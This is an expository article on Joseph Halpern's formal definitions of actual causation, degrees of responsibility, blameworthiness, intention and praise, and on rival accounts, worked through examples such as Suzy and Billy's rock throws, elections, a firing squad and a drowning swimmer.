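# Formal definitions of blame, responsibility, intention and harm: Joseph Halpern's programme and its rivals

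## What a formal definition of blame needs: causes, beliefs and alternatives

Formal definitions of blame, responsibility, intention and harm express these moral notions in mathematics, precisely enough that a person or program given a full description of a case could work out the verdict. The subject lies between computer science and moral philosophy, and much of it goes back to Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and his coauthors.

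Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, used the case of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug he prescribed to distinguish causation from blame, which ordinary talk often treats as one thing. The treatment caused the death, whatever the doctor's state of mind. But if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, perhaps nobody should blame him for the death. Courts, though, often care less about what a doctor knew than about what he should have known. Blame also depends on what else he could have done. If the patient would have died under any other treatment, it is hard to say what the doctor did wrong. A definition of blame therefore needs to express what caused what, what the person believed or ought to have believed, and which other actions were open to him.

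Philosophers have discussed all of this at length, usually as a control condition and a knowledge condition on responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* initially treats the two as distinct, though some philosophers fold the second into the first. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Toronto's *Perspectives on Ethics*, Halpern counted hundreds of books and thousands of papers on responsibility, blameworthiness and intention, but "surprisingly little work" on defining them formally. He argued that AI agents could not apply these notions without formal definitions. A human reader can guess what a theory of causation means by "sufficient condition", but a program cannot. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, later divided the demand into two requirements, that people should be able to apply the definition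 to an AI system's decisions and that the system should be able to use it while deciding.

Halpern came to the topic from outside moral philosophy. The Cornell Daily Sun's *'A Renaissance Man'* (2026) reports that he joined Cornell in 1996, chaired its computer science department from 2010 to 2014 and won the Gödel and Dijkstra prizes. By his own account, he once spoke to economists at Princeton, as a mathematician by degree and a computer scientist by choice, about a subject that mainly philosophers study. He died on 13 February 2026, aged 72 (obituary, Bangs Funeral Home, 2026).

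### Causal models

Halpern's definitions all rest on causal models, which he took from earlier work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and formalized. A causal model consists of variables and equations. For example, a forest might burn down on a day when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a lit match. Three variables, each with the value 1 or 0, are enough to describe this case: L for lightning, MD for the dropped match and FF for the forest fire. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD), so FF is 1 whenever at least one of the other two is. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD).

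The equals sign here works like an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, but not the reverse. If a volcano sets the forest alight, it does not follow that anyone dropped a match. Halpern attributed the one-way direction of causation to this asymmetry.

Background variables, whose values come from outside the model, determine whether the lightning strikes and whether the arsonist acts. A choice of values for them is called a context. Halpern confined himself to models without feedback, in which the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. Given a context, solving the equations in that order gives exactly one solution, which is what actually happens.

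The last piece is the intervention, which lets us calculate what would have happened if something had been different. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had not dropped his match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0, leave every other equation unchanged and solve again. With lightning in the context, the first version of the model gives FF = max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest still burns. The second gives FF = min(1, 0) = 0, so the forest survives.

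Lightning does not always start a fire. Halpern still preferred to keep the equations deterministic and to put whatever makes the difference, such as the dryness of the wood, into the context. Uncertainty is then about which context or which model is the true one.

Halpern defines causation using models whose equations already describe causal influence. He argued that this is not circular, because the equations only record the general effects of interventions, on which people mostly agree, while the definition determines which particular event caused which particular outcome. For example, the equations might record that smoking causes lung cancer, and the definition would then be used to decide whether David's smoking caused his cancer. This answer seems right, but the verdict still depends a good deal on whoever builds the model. If no variable stands for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause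 of the fire. Most people would accept that for an ordinary fire, but not for one on Mount Everest, where oxygen is scarce. Two people with different models may reach opposite verdicts from the same definition. Halpern counted this as an advantage because it moves the dispute to which model describes the world better, a question lawyers already argue about. The advantage is smaller for a machine, since someone must settle that dispute before the machine can compute anything.

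### Suzy, Billy and the three conditions

The obvious test for a cause, the but-for test used in law, can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she had not thrown. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause of the breakage, though nearly everyone thinks it is.

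In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner model the story with three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not, so BT = 1 − ST. The bottle shatters if either of them throws, so BS = ST or BT. In the context where Suzy throws, ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1.

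Their test for causes comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, the third version of a definition that Halpern and Pearl had first published in 2001. An event X = x, or a combination of several such events, is an actual cause of an outcome in a given model and context if it meets three conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome actually happened.
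2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds these at the values they actually had and changes X to some other value, the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

If the set in the second condition is empty, that condition is just the but-for test. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the definition also lets us hold other facts fixed. Billy did not throw, so we can hold BT at 0 while changing ST to 0.

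| Situation | ST | BT | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, Billy responds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BT held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row applies the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails because the bottle still breaks. In the third row the bottle stays whole, so the throw meets the second condition. It meets the first because Suzy did throw and the bottle did break. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, dropping a cigarette *and sneezing* would be a cause of a fire. A single throw includes no such additions, so Suzy's throw meets all three conditions and is an actual cause.

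The word "actually" in the second condition is crucial in the more common version of the story, where Billy also throws but Suzy's rock gets there first. BT is now 1, so it cannot be held at 0. In a model with only the three variables, the two throws together form a cause, each throw is part of it, and the children's roles are indistinguishable. Halpern, as in his earlier work with Pearl, adds two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it, where Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not. BH is actually 0, and if it is held there and Suzy does not throw, the bottle does not break. The same approach does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. So Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not, but only in a model detailed enough to represent whose rock hits the bottle.

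The two earlier versions of the definition also permitted values that the variables never had, though a further clause restricted this, and they counted some odd things as causes. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, since it would have saved him had there been poison. Under the modified version it is not a cause, because there was no poison. Halpern proved that anything that is even part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so the modified definition is stricter in that sense. All three agree about but-for causes. Halpern did not claim to have found the correct definition. He wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the most one could hope to show was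 that a definition is useful.

In an example that Halpern took from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put the antidote in and the assassin wants to make him look good. The victim survives. Few people would call the antidote a cause of the survival, since it only undid a danger it had created, yet every version of the definition counts it as one. If A stands for the antidote and N for the absence of poison, then N = 1 − A, and the victim survives if A or N holds. These are the equations of Suzy and Billy with the letters changed, so no definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can count Suzy as a cause but not the bodyguard. Halpern therefore added a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and ignored alternatives less normal than what really happened. This can give the wanted answer, but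 it requires the modeller to judge what is normal.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote that any other definition of causation that relies on counterfactuals could replace this one without changing their definitions of blameworthiness and intention, so their account depends less on the outcome of such disputes. They did consider counterfactuals necessary, and they doubted that earlier formal work on responsibility, such as the "seeing to it that" logics, could handle the standard examples of causation. Those logics express what a group can bring about regardless of what everyone else does, and the doubt arose because they cannot express what would have happened otherwise.

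### Beliefs, utilities and the three-part recipe

Suzy's throw is a cause regardless of what she believed or wanted. To account for beliefs, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use what they call an epistemic state, which has two parts. The first is a probability distribution over pairs of a causal model and a context, which describes how likely the agent thinks each possible situation is before acting. The second is a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete way things could turn out.

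Suppose Suzy thinks it 90 percent likely that Billy is ready with his rock and 10 percent likely that he has gone home. The bottle is certain to break if she throws, and breaks with probability 0.9 if she does not. Given her beliefs, throwing raises the probability that the bottle breaks by only 0.1, even though her throw is fully a cause of the breakage.

The probability distribution used to judge an agent need not be the one he actually had. A man who drives home after several bottles of beer may sincerely believe that the chance of an accident is close to zero, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner see no reason to excuse him for that. Similarly, they judge a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings by the distribution he would have had after reading them. The definitions work with any distribution, so they don't settle the old dispute about what a reasonable person would have believed.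 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this, along with the more basic worry that nobody has a complete set of probabilities and utilities.

Using these elements, they proposed that a judgment of moral responsibility needs causation, blameworthiness and intention, and claimed that psychologists generally agree. The degree of blameworthiness is roughly how far some other action would have lowered the probability of the outcome, discounted if that action would have been a greater burden on the agent. An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if he would have acted differently had his action had no effect on that outcome.

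The trolley problem shows why causation, blameworthiness and intention need separate definitions. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A bystander who pulls the lever causes that one death by the but-for test. He is also fully blameworthy for it in the technical sense, because leaving the lever alone would have reduced its probability from 1 to 0. But he does not intend the death, since he would also have pulled the lever if the side track had been empty. Most people think he acts permissibly, and a definition with only causation and blameworthiness would leave out the reason, his lack of intent.

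Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how the three parts combine into one verdict, because it was not clear to them how to weigh intention and blameworthiness together. Beckers says more bluntly that they never explicitly define moral responsibility. A program running their definitions would return separate answers about cause, blameworthiness and intention, and would still need a rule from outside the definitions to turn those answers into "responsible" or "not responsible".

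### Looking forward and looking back

The parts also apply at different times. Causation is judged in retrospect, because whether the drug killed the patient depends on what happened after he took it. Blameworthiness is forward-looking. It depends only on what the doctor believed, or should have believed, when he wrote the prescription, so it is the same even if the patient survives by luck. Whether someone intended an action can be judged only after he acts, since nobody can have intended an action he never performed, but the outcome he means to bring about is settled beforehand.

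People seem to make this distinction in their moral judgments, even though English uses "blame" for both sides of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments, published by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in 2008, in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but judged how much punishment he deserved by the harm he actually caused as well. An inquiry after an accident needs both the forward-looking and the backward-looking parts of blame. A machine choosing its next action can use only the forward-looking parts, especially blameworthiness, because the action has not caused anything yet.

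### Three families and one overworked word

Views of responsibility fall into three families. Halpern and his co-authors divide responsibility into parts that they define separately, some of them in degrees and relative to an epistemic state. Beckers, like the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees before him, holds an agent responsible only for an outcome that the agent caused and could have avoided causing. Braham and van Hees count as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome (a NESS cause). On the third view, an agent is responsible for an outcome if he had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov call this counterfactual responsibility in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025).

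The third view needs no account of causation, but it has difficulty with groups. Often no single member could have prevented the outcome, so nobody counts as responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. The families also borrow from one another. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes its notion of causation from the line of work that Halpern and Pearl began, adds degrees of responsibility to a logic of what agents can achieve by their strategies, and works out how agents would act if each weighed its reward against the responsibility it might incur.

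These authors all use the word "responsibility", but in different senses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admitted that what they call blameworthiness is close to what others call responsibility, since many people would not *blame* the bystander at the lever but would still hold him *responsible* for the one death. On their reading, the psychologist Bernard Weiner used "responsibility" for roughly their blameworthiness and "blame" for blameworthiness together with intention. Halpern used both words differently in a 2004 paper with the computer scientist Hana Chockler. In that paper, the degree of responsibility is a number that depends only on the causal facts, not on beliefs or utilities, and the degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, given an epistemic state.

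## Responsibility as closeness to being decisive

Causation, as Halpern and Pearl defined it, is all or nothing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) wanted a measure that comes in degrees. Their main example is an election that Mr B wins against Mr G by 11 votes to 0. The but-for test counts no vote as a cause of the victory, because Mr B would still have won 10–1 if any one voter had switched. The version of the Halpern-Pearl definition in use when they submitted the paper in 2003 counts all eleven votes as causes. It also counts the six winning votes as causes in a 6–5 election, where any one of the six could have reversed the result. Yet a voter who went along with ten others seems less responsible for the victory than one whose vote decided it.

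### Counting changes

An event is decisive for an outcome if it is a but-for cause of that outcome. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change to make the event decisive. These changes must leave the outcome in place as long as the event itself stays as it was. An event that is not a cause at all has degree 0.

In the 6–5 election no changes are necessary, so k = 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five other people must switch to Mr G to bring the vote to 6–5, where one more switch would defeat Mr B, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. If the vote had been 1001–0, the degree would have been 1/501. People who voted for the loser always have degree 0.

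Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They total 11/6 for the eleven voters and 6 for the six voters, so a degree of 1/6 does not mean a sixth of the responsibility, and dividing a fine would require a different rule. The size of the winning side does not matter in itself either. A voter on the winning side has degree 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election, though in the second he might reasonably object that ninety-nine others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern raised this case and thought that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The formula 1/(k+1) is also a choice, since any quantity that starts at 1 and falls as k grows would put the cases in the same order. Whether people's judgments follow this particular formula is a question for experiments.

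Chockler, Halpern and the computer scientist Orna Kupferman applied the measure to checking programs, where engineers want to know how critical each state of a system is. Suppose a specification requires some condition to hold at least once during a run. If it holds in only one state, that state has degree 1 and a fault there violates the specification. If it holds in three states, each has degree 1/3 and the specification is still met if any two fail. Low degrees can also be a warning, because perhaps the specification should have required the condition to hold three times.

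### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility takes all the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows for what the agent knew. One takes each situation the agent considered possible before acting, works out the degree of responsibility his action would have in it, multiplies by the probability he gave that situation, and adds up the results:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

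Their illustration is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But before firing, each assigned a probability of 1/10 to having the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

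A marksman's degree of blame equals the probability he gave to having the bullet. If he fired a blank but was certain that he had the bullet, he has responsibility 0 and blame 1, which seems right because he believed that he was killing someone. If he had the bullet but was certain that he had a blank, he has responsibility 1 and blame 0. This seems less right if he could easily have checked, which is why Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be calculated from the beliefs he should have had.

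They mention a third possibility, the beliefs one would have after the event, and note that different legal theories have used all three. The choice can change the answer a good deal. In an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs the neighbour $300. In their model, 20 percent of people would catch a cold anyway, 10 percent would catch one only if Joe sprayed, and 70 percent would not catch one in either case. Before anyone is ill, the chance that spraying makes the difference is 0.1, so the expected damage is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, he cannot be among the 70 percent, so the chance rises to 1/3 and the damages to $100. Over a hundred neighbours, both methods give a total of $3,000, either as $30 for each neighbour or as $100 for each of the thirty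 who fall ill.

### Restating the measure for a new definition of cause

The measure depended on imagining five voters switching sides, which the earlier definitions of cause allowed but Halpern's modified 2015 definition does not. If the other ten votes stay as they were, Mr B wins whatever the eleventh voter does, so no single vote in the 11–0 election is a cause. Any six votes together are a cause, because changing six would have defeated Mr B and changing five would not. Since each vote is only part of such a cause, applying the 2004 wording to the new definition would give every voter a degree of responsibility of 0.

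*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives the repaired version, taken from Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*. An event now has some responsibility if it is part of a cause. Its degree of responsibility is 1/m, where m is the smallest possible sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number that must be held fixed to show that it is a cause. The table compares the two versions.

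| Case | Changes needed (k) | 1/(k+1) | Variables in the cause + held fixed (m) | 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 | 6 + 0 | 1/6 |
| One winning vote in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| One winning vote in a 17–2 win | 7 | 1/8 | 8 + 0 | 1/8 |
| Suzy's throw, when her rock arrives first | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1/2 |

The degrees of responsibility in the voting example stay the same, because the k votes that must switch, together with the voter's own, form a cause with k + 1 members. Suzy's degree changes. Showing that her throw broke the bottle requires holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it, and the new rule counts variables held at their actual values, which the old rule did not. The definition of blame is unchanged except that it uses the new degrees.

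The modified definition of cause also removed an oddity that the philosopher Jonathan Livengood had found in elections with three candidates. Suppose A beats B by 17–2 and a third candidate, C, gets no votes. Under the earlier definitions, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could have produced a tie by also switching to C. Each of B's voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for A's victory, despite having voted against A. Under the modified definition, their degree is 0, because the eight switches would have been enough to defeat A if they had gone to B.

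The stricter definition has a drawback when one wrongdoer does more than enough to cause the harm alone. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. A is a cause and B is not, since the fish would have died whatever B did. The law, however, would typically treat B as a contributor. Halpern responded by looking at B's degree of blame. Suppose B thought it equally likely that A would dump 100 kilograms or 40. If A dumped 40, B's 60 would be decisive, so B's degree of blame is 1/2 even though its degree of responsibility is 0.

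### What the count ignores

The rule counts changes regardless of how likely they were. Five voters who nearly switched count the same as five who would never have switched. The degree of blame does not correct this, because its probabilities concern which situation the agent is in, and changes within each situation are still counted the same way. A voter who is certain that the result will be 11–0, and therefore that his own vote will make no difference, still has a degree of blame of 1/6. This is defensible, since otherwise nobody would have any blame for a disastrous unanimous vote, but the 1/6 then does not measure the risk he believed he was creating.

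The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into variables. If one person casts five of the eleven votes by proxy and the model represents all five with a single variable, then one change can make another voter decisive, and that voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggested giving variables weights, so that an event's degree is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weights of the variables that have to change. If the proxy variable has a weight of 5 and the other voter's has a weight of 1, that voter's degree is again 1/6.

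Their example for the weights is mistaken, however. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. They gave each person a degree of 1/2 without weights and wanted the weights to give the first person more. But the porch would have held either load alone, so both people were decisive and both have degree 1, with or without weights. The proposal does work if the porch can bear only 50 pounds. Either load would then be enough to collapse it, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

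A more serious objection is that other people's wrongdoing lowers one's own degree of responsibility. In the team plans that Alechina and colleagues study, an agent who alone fails to do his task has degree 1 for the failure of the plan. If the plan has n tasks and nobody does any of them, each undone task has degree 1/n. They wanted this result because each omission seems less of a cause when there are others. But American tort law often holds each wrongdoer fully liable anyway, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledged. If two people break a $100 bottle with rocks and either rock would have been enough, each person has degree 1/2, but the owner can recover the whole $100 from one of them if the other has no money.

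They also deliberately left out intention and the alternatives open to the agent. They wrote that President Truman was certainly partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed, and their measure accounts for neither.

### Ranking causes by how normal they are

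Omissions show most clearly why counting the changes needed to make a cause decisive is not enough. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses a homeowner who goes on holiday during a hot, dry spell. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been milder or if the neighbour had watered them, so both the heat and the omission are but-for causes with degree of responsibility 1. The same is true of the failure of everyone else in the street to water them. Some philosophers hold that the weather caused the death and the neighbour's negligence did not, while others disagree. No definition based only on the equations can satisfy both sides.

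Halpern and Hitchcock's remedy is the normality ranking that Halpern applied to the bodyguard and the antidote. It compares worlds, which are assignments of values to all the variables in the model, and it may leave some pairs unranked. They use the term "witness" for a world that demonstrates an event's causal role. To count as a cause, an event must have a witness at least as normal as the actual world. If several events qualify, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause.

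In one witness for the flowers, the weather is mild and nobody waters them. In the other, it is hot and the neighbour waters them. Suppose that the heat is unusual and the neighbour never agreed to help. Then the mild world is more normal than the actual one, so the heat is a cause. A world in which he waters a stranger's flowers unasked is less normal than the actual one, so his omission is not a cause. If he had promised to water them, the second world would also be more normal than the actual one, and his omission would be a cause. It would be a better cause than the heat if breaking such a promise departs further from the normal than a hot week in summer. The others in the street promised nothing, so their omissions are not causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) treats doctors similarly: when nobody treats a sick patient, the doctor assigned to him is a cause of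 his continued sickness and the other doctors are not.

This deals with omissions well, but the answer comes almost entirely from the ranking. If hot weather is usual for the season and nobody promised anything, neither witness is normal enough, so nothing counts as a cause of the flowers' death. Normality is also ambiguous. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) notes that it covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. The two conflict if neighbours usually forget their promises, because watering is then unusual but still what ought to happen. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) grants that the ranking makes causation partly subjective and treats the causal model as the objective core. That subjectivity may be acceptable in a theory of how people talk about causes. It is more awkward in a definition of blame, because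 the definition then takes as an input the judgment that the neighbour should have watered the flowers.

The ranking does not repair the 1/(k+1) rule itself. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the two gradings as quite different in spirit, and they left several puzzles about voting for later work. Their ranking shows which of two causes is better but not by how much, so one cannot average it over an epistemic state to get a degree of blame. It also does not reflect motive or effort. Three neighbours who broke the same promise to water the flowers can rank as equally good causes, even if one wanted the flowers dead, one forgot and one would have had to drive all night to water them.

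## Blameworthiness as avoidable risk, discounted by cost

A neighbour who would have had to drive all night to water the flowers seems less to blame for their death than one who only had to cross the street. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness accounts for this difference. It also uses the agent's estimate of the risk instead of counting changes, as Chockler and Halpern did. The voter who is certain of an 11–0 result therefore has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, not 1/6.

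### Risk, cost and the best alternative

The measure compares what the agent did with each of the other actions open to him. For each alternative, one first works out how much less likely the outcome would have been:

reduction in risk = probability of the outcome given what he did − probability given the alternative

If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, the reduction counts as 0. The probability of the outcome under each action is the total probability of the situations, among those the agent considered possible, in which that action would lead to the outcome. These probabilities describe what would follow from an intervention, so calling an ambulance does not count as raising the risk of death just because people die more often where someone has called one.

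Blame based on risk alone would be harsh. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. The reduction in risk is 1, the highest possible, yet people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die for another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore discount the reduction in risk by the cost of the alternative, which may be effort, time, danger or emotional strain. Cao and Naumov (2019) point out in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* that the philosopher Shelly Kagan had already suggested that the more people would have had to sacrifice to prevent something, the less blame they deserve for failing to prevent it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had thought that taking cost into account was new.

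To calculate the cost of an action, the modeller picks out the variables that describe its burdens. In each situation the agent considers possible, the modeller sets these variables to the values they would have if the agent took the action, and notes how much utility is lost. The expected cost is the average loss, weighted by the probability of each situation. Only burdens count, so Bob's death is a cost of saving Tom, and Tom's survival does not reduce that cost.

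The last element is a number N, which determines how much cost matters and must be larger than the cost of any available action. The score for each alternative is:

score = reduction in risk × (N − extra cost) / N

The extra cost is the cost of the alternative minus the cost of what the agent did, or 0 if the alternative would have cost no more. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest score among the alternatives.

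Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and a man on the beach does nothing, which leaves her with a 0.9 chance of dying. He could have swum out to rescue her or called for help. Doing nothing has a cost of 0, and N is 100.

| Alternative | Chance of death | Reduction in risk | Extra cost | Discount factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0.2 | 0.7 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Calling for help | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

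His degree of blameworthiness for her death is 0.49. If he had called for help, it would have been 0.225, since a rescue would have reduced the risk by a further 0.3 at an extra cost of 25. If he had attempted the rescue, it would have been 0 even if she had drowned, because no other option was safer for her.

Since only the highest score counts, an additional option can raise the degree of blameworthiness but never lower it, which can make the measure demanding. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle 2018) describes a program that calculates the measure from data and lets the user choose N. In one of its trolley problems, a bystander can flip a switch that works with probability 0.6, sending the trolley towards one person instead of five. He can also jump in front of the trolley, which is certain to save everyone else. Compared with doing nothing,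 flipping the switch gives him no blameworthiness for the deaths of the five. But his overall degree is 0.307 because he could have sacrificed himself, though most people would probably not blame him at all. Hammond and Belle had already discounted heavily for cost, setting N only 10 percent above its lowest permitted value.

### How much depends on N

In the beach example N can be any number above 30. The table shows what happens as it grows.

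| N | Score for rescue | Score for calling for help | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.679 | 0.398 | 0.679 |
| no limit | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

When N is small, cost matters a lot, and the man is most to blame for not calling for help. Once N exceeds about 63, he is most to blame for not swimming out. When N is very large, cost hardly matters, and his degree of blameworthiness is close to the undiscounted reduction in risk. Depending on N, that degree can be anywhere from just over 1/3 to just under 0.7.

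Bob's case is more extreme. If his life has a cost of 95, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is 0.05 when N is 100 and 0.905 when N is 1,000. It never reaches 0, because N is always larger than the cost.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. N has to vary because the discount does not depend on what is at stake. When N is 100, an extra cost of 30 removes 30 percent of the score whether the outcome is a drowned child or a spoiled picnic. Most people would accept the risk of a broken arm as an excuse for letting the picnic spoil, but not for letting the child drown. The formula can reflect this only if someone chooses a larger N for the child, which requires already having a view about how much a person should bear to save a child's life. N also depends on the scale of the utilities, so if we multiply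 all the utilities by ten, we must multiply N by ten to get the same answer.

### Blameworthy for which outcome?

A person can be blameworthy for one result of an action and not for another. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, six people die if an agent does not pull a lever. If he pulls it, the first five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. The agent does not pull it. Before any discount for cost, his degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the other five, because pulling the lever would have reduced only the sixth person's risk of dying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding which charges to bring.

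The degree of blameworthiness therefore depends on how one describes the outcome. The agent's degree is 0.8 for "all six die" and 0 for "at least five die", though both describe what happened. Someone has to choose which outcomes to evaluate before calculating the degree.

They also have to decide which outcomes are bad, because the formula does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If Bob could have shot Tom at no cost to himself but does nothing, and Tom lives, Bob's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's being alive is 1. A firefighter who breaks down a door to reach a child is fully blameworthy for the broken door if leaving it alone would have been no harder. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers lists what a definition of blame would need beyond responsibility: whether the outcome was good or bad, whether it was better or worse than the one it prevented, and what acting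 cost the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula includes only the last of these. Beckers uses their measure, without the discount for cost, only to express the knowledge condition on responsibility.

### Why praise needs its own formula

Applying the same formula to good outcomes would give Bob undeserved praise for not shooting Tom, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make three changes to measure praise. They compare the action only with a default action, which is what people would expect the agent to do, often nothing. They let cost increase praise, because risking one's life to help someone is especially admirable. And they give no praise for an outcome the agent did not intend, though he may well be blameworthy for an unintended bad outcome.

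Their idea was to start from the amount p by which the action makes the good outcome more likely than the default does, and to raise this towards 1 as the action becomes more costly. The formula they printed does not do this. Using M in place of N, it is:

p + (1 − p) × (M + extra cost) / M

For the beach rescue, with doing nothing as the default and M = 100, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 1.09, although they introduced it to keep the result from exceeding 1. Removing the first M in the brackets gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 for the rescue and 0.43 for calling for help. The corrected result stays between p and 1 as long as the extra cost is no larger than M, which fits their description.

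An agent might make a needless effort for the sake of some other outcome. To avoid rewarding this, they corrected the formula to count only the cost of the least costly action that is at least as effective as the one the agent took. Suppose throwing a lifebelt would have cost 10 and worked just as well as swimming out. A man who swims out anyway, perhaps to impress the people on the beach, then has a degree of praiseworthiness of 0.73 instead of 0.79.

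The default action depends on social expectations. If the man is a lifeguard on duty, people expect him to swim out, so the rescue is the default and earns him no praise, though it would earn anyone else on the beach a good deal. This seems roughly right, but the modeller has to know what people expect of lifeguards.

### Whose beliefs count

Judging an agent by his own beliefs may be too lenient, as the cases of the drunk driver and the lazy doctor showed. The choice of beliefs can matter a lot, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the doctor believes that a drug is harmless to a patient with a heart condition, but according to the warnings he didn't read, her risk of death is 0.3. Another drug would have carried no risk and been no more trouble to him. His degree of blameworthiness for her death is 0 by his own beliefs and 0.3 by the beliefs he would have had after reading the warnings.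 If the driver thought his chance of hitting someone was 1 in 1,000 and a sober person would have put it at 1 in 20, his degree rises from 0.001 to 0.05 before any discount for the cost of a taxi.

It makes sense to replace the doctor's beliefs, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow, because by his own beliefs he might get little blame even for leaving the warnings unread earlier. Suppose he thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that they would reveal a risk like this one. By those beliefs, reading them would have lowered the chance of a death by only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, and most people would blame him more than that.

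Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, likewise hold the drunk driver to the beliefs he ought to have had. Because cost is an expected value, it also depends on which beliefs are used. If the man on the beach believes the water is full of sharks, a rescue has a high expected cost and he gets a large discount. If he had no good reason to believe this, a judge using reasonable beliefs would remove the discount.

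People will disagree about what is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested, as a topic for further research, using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If reasonable doctors would put the patient's risk anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the result would be a range from 0.1 to 0.3, which at least shows the disagreement.

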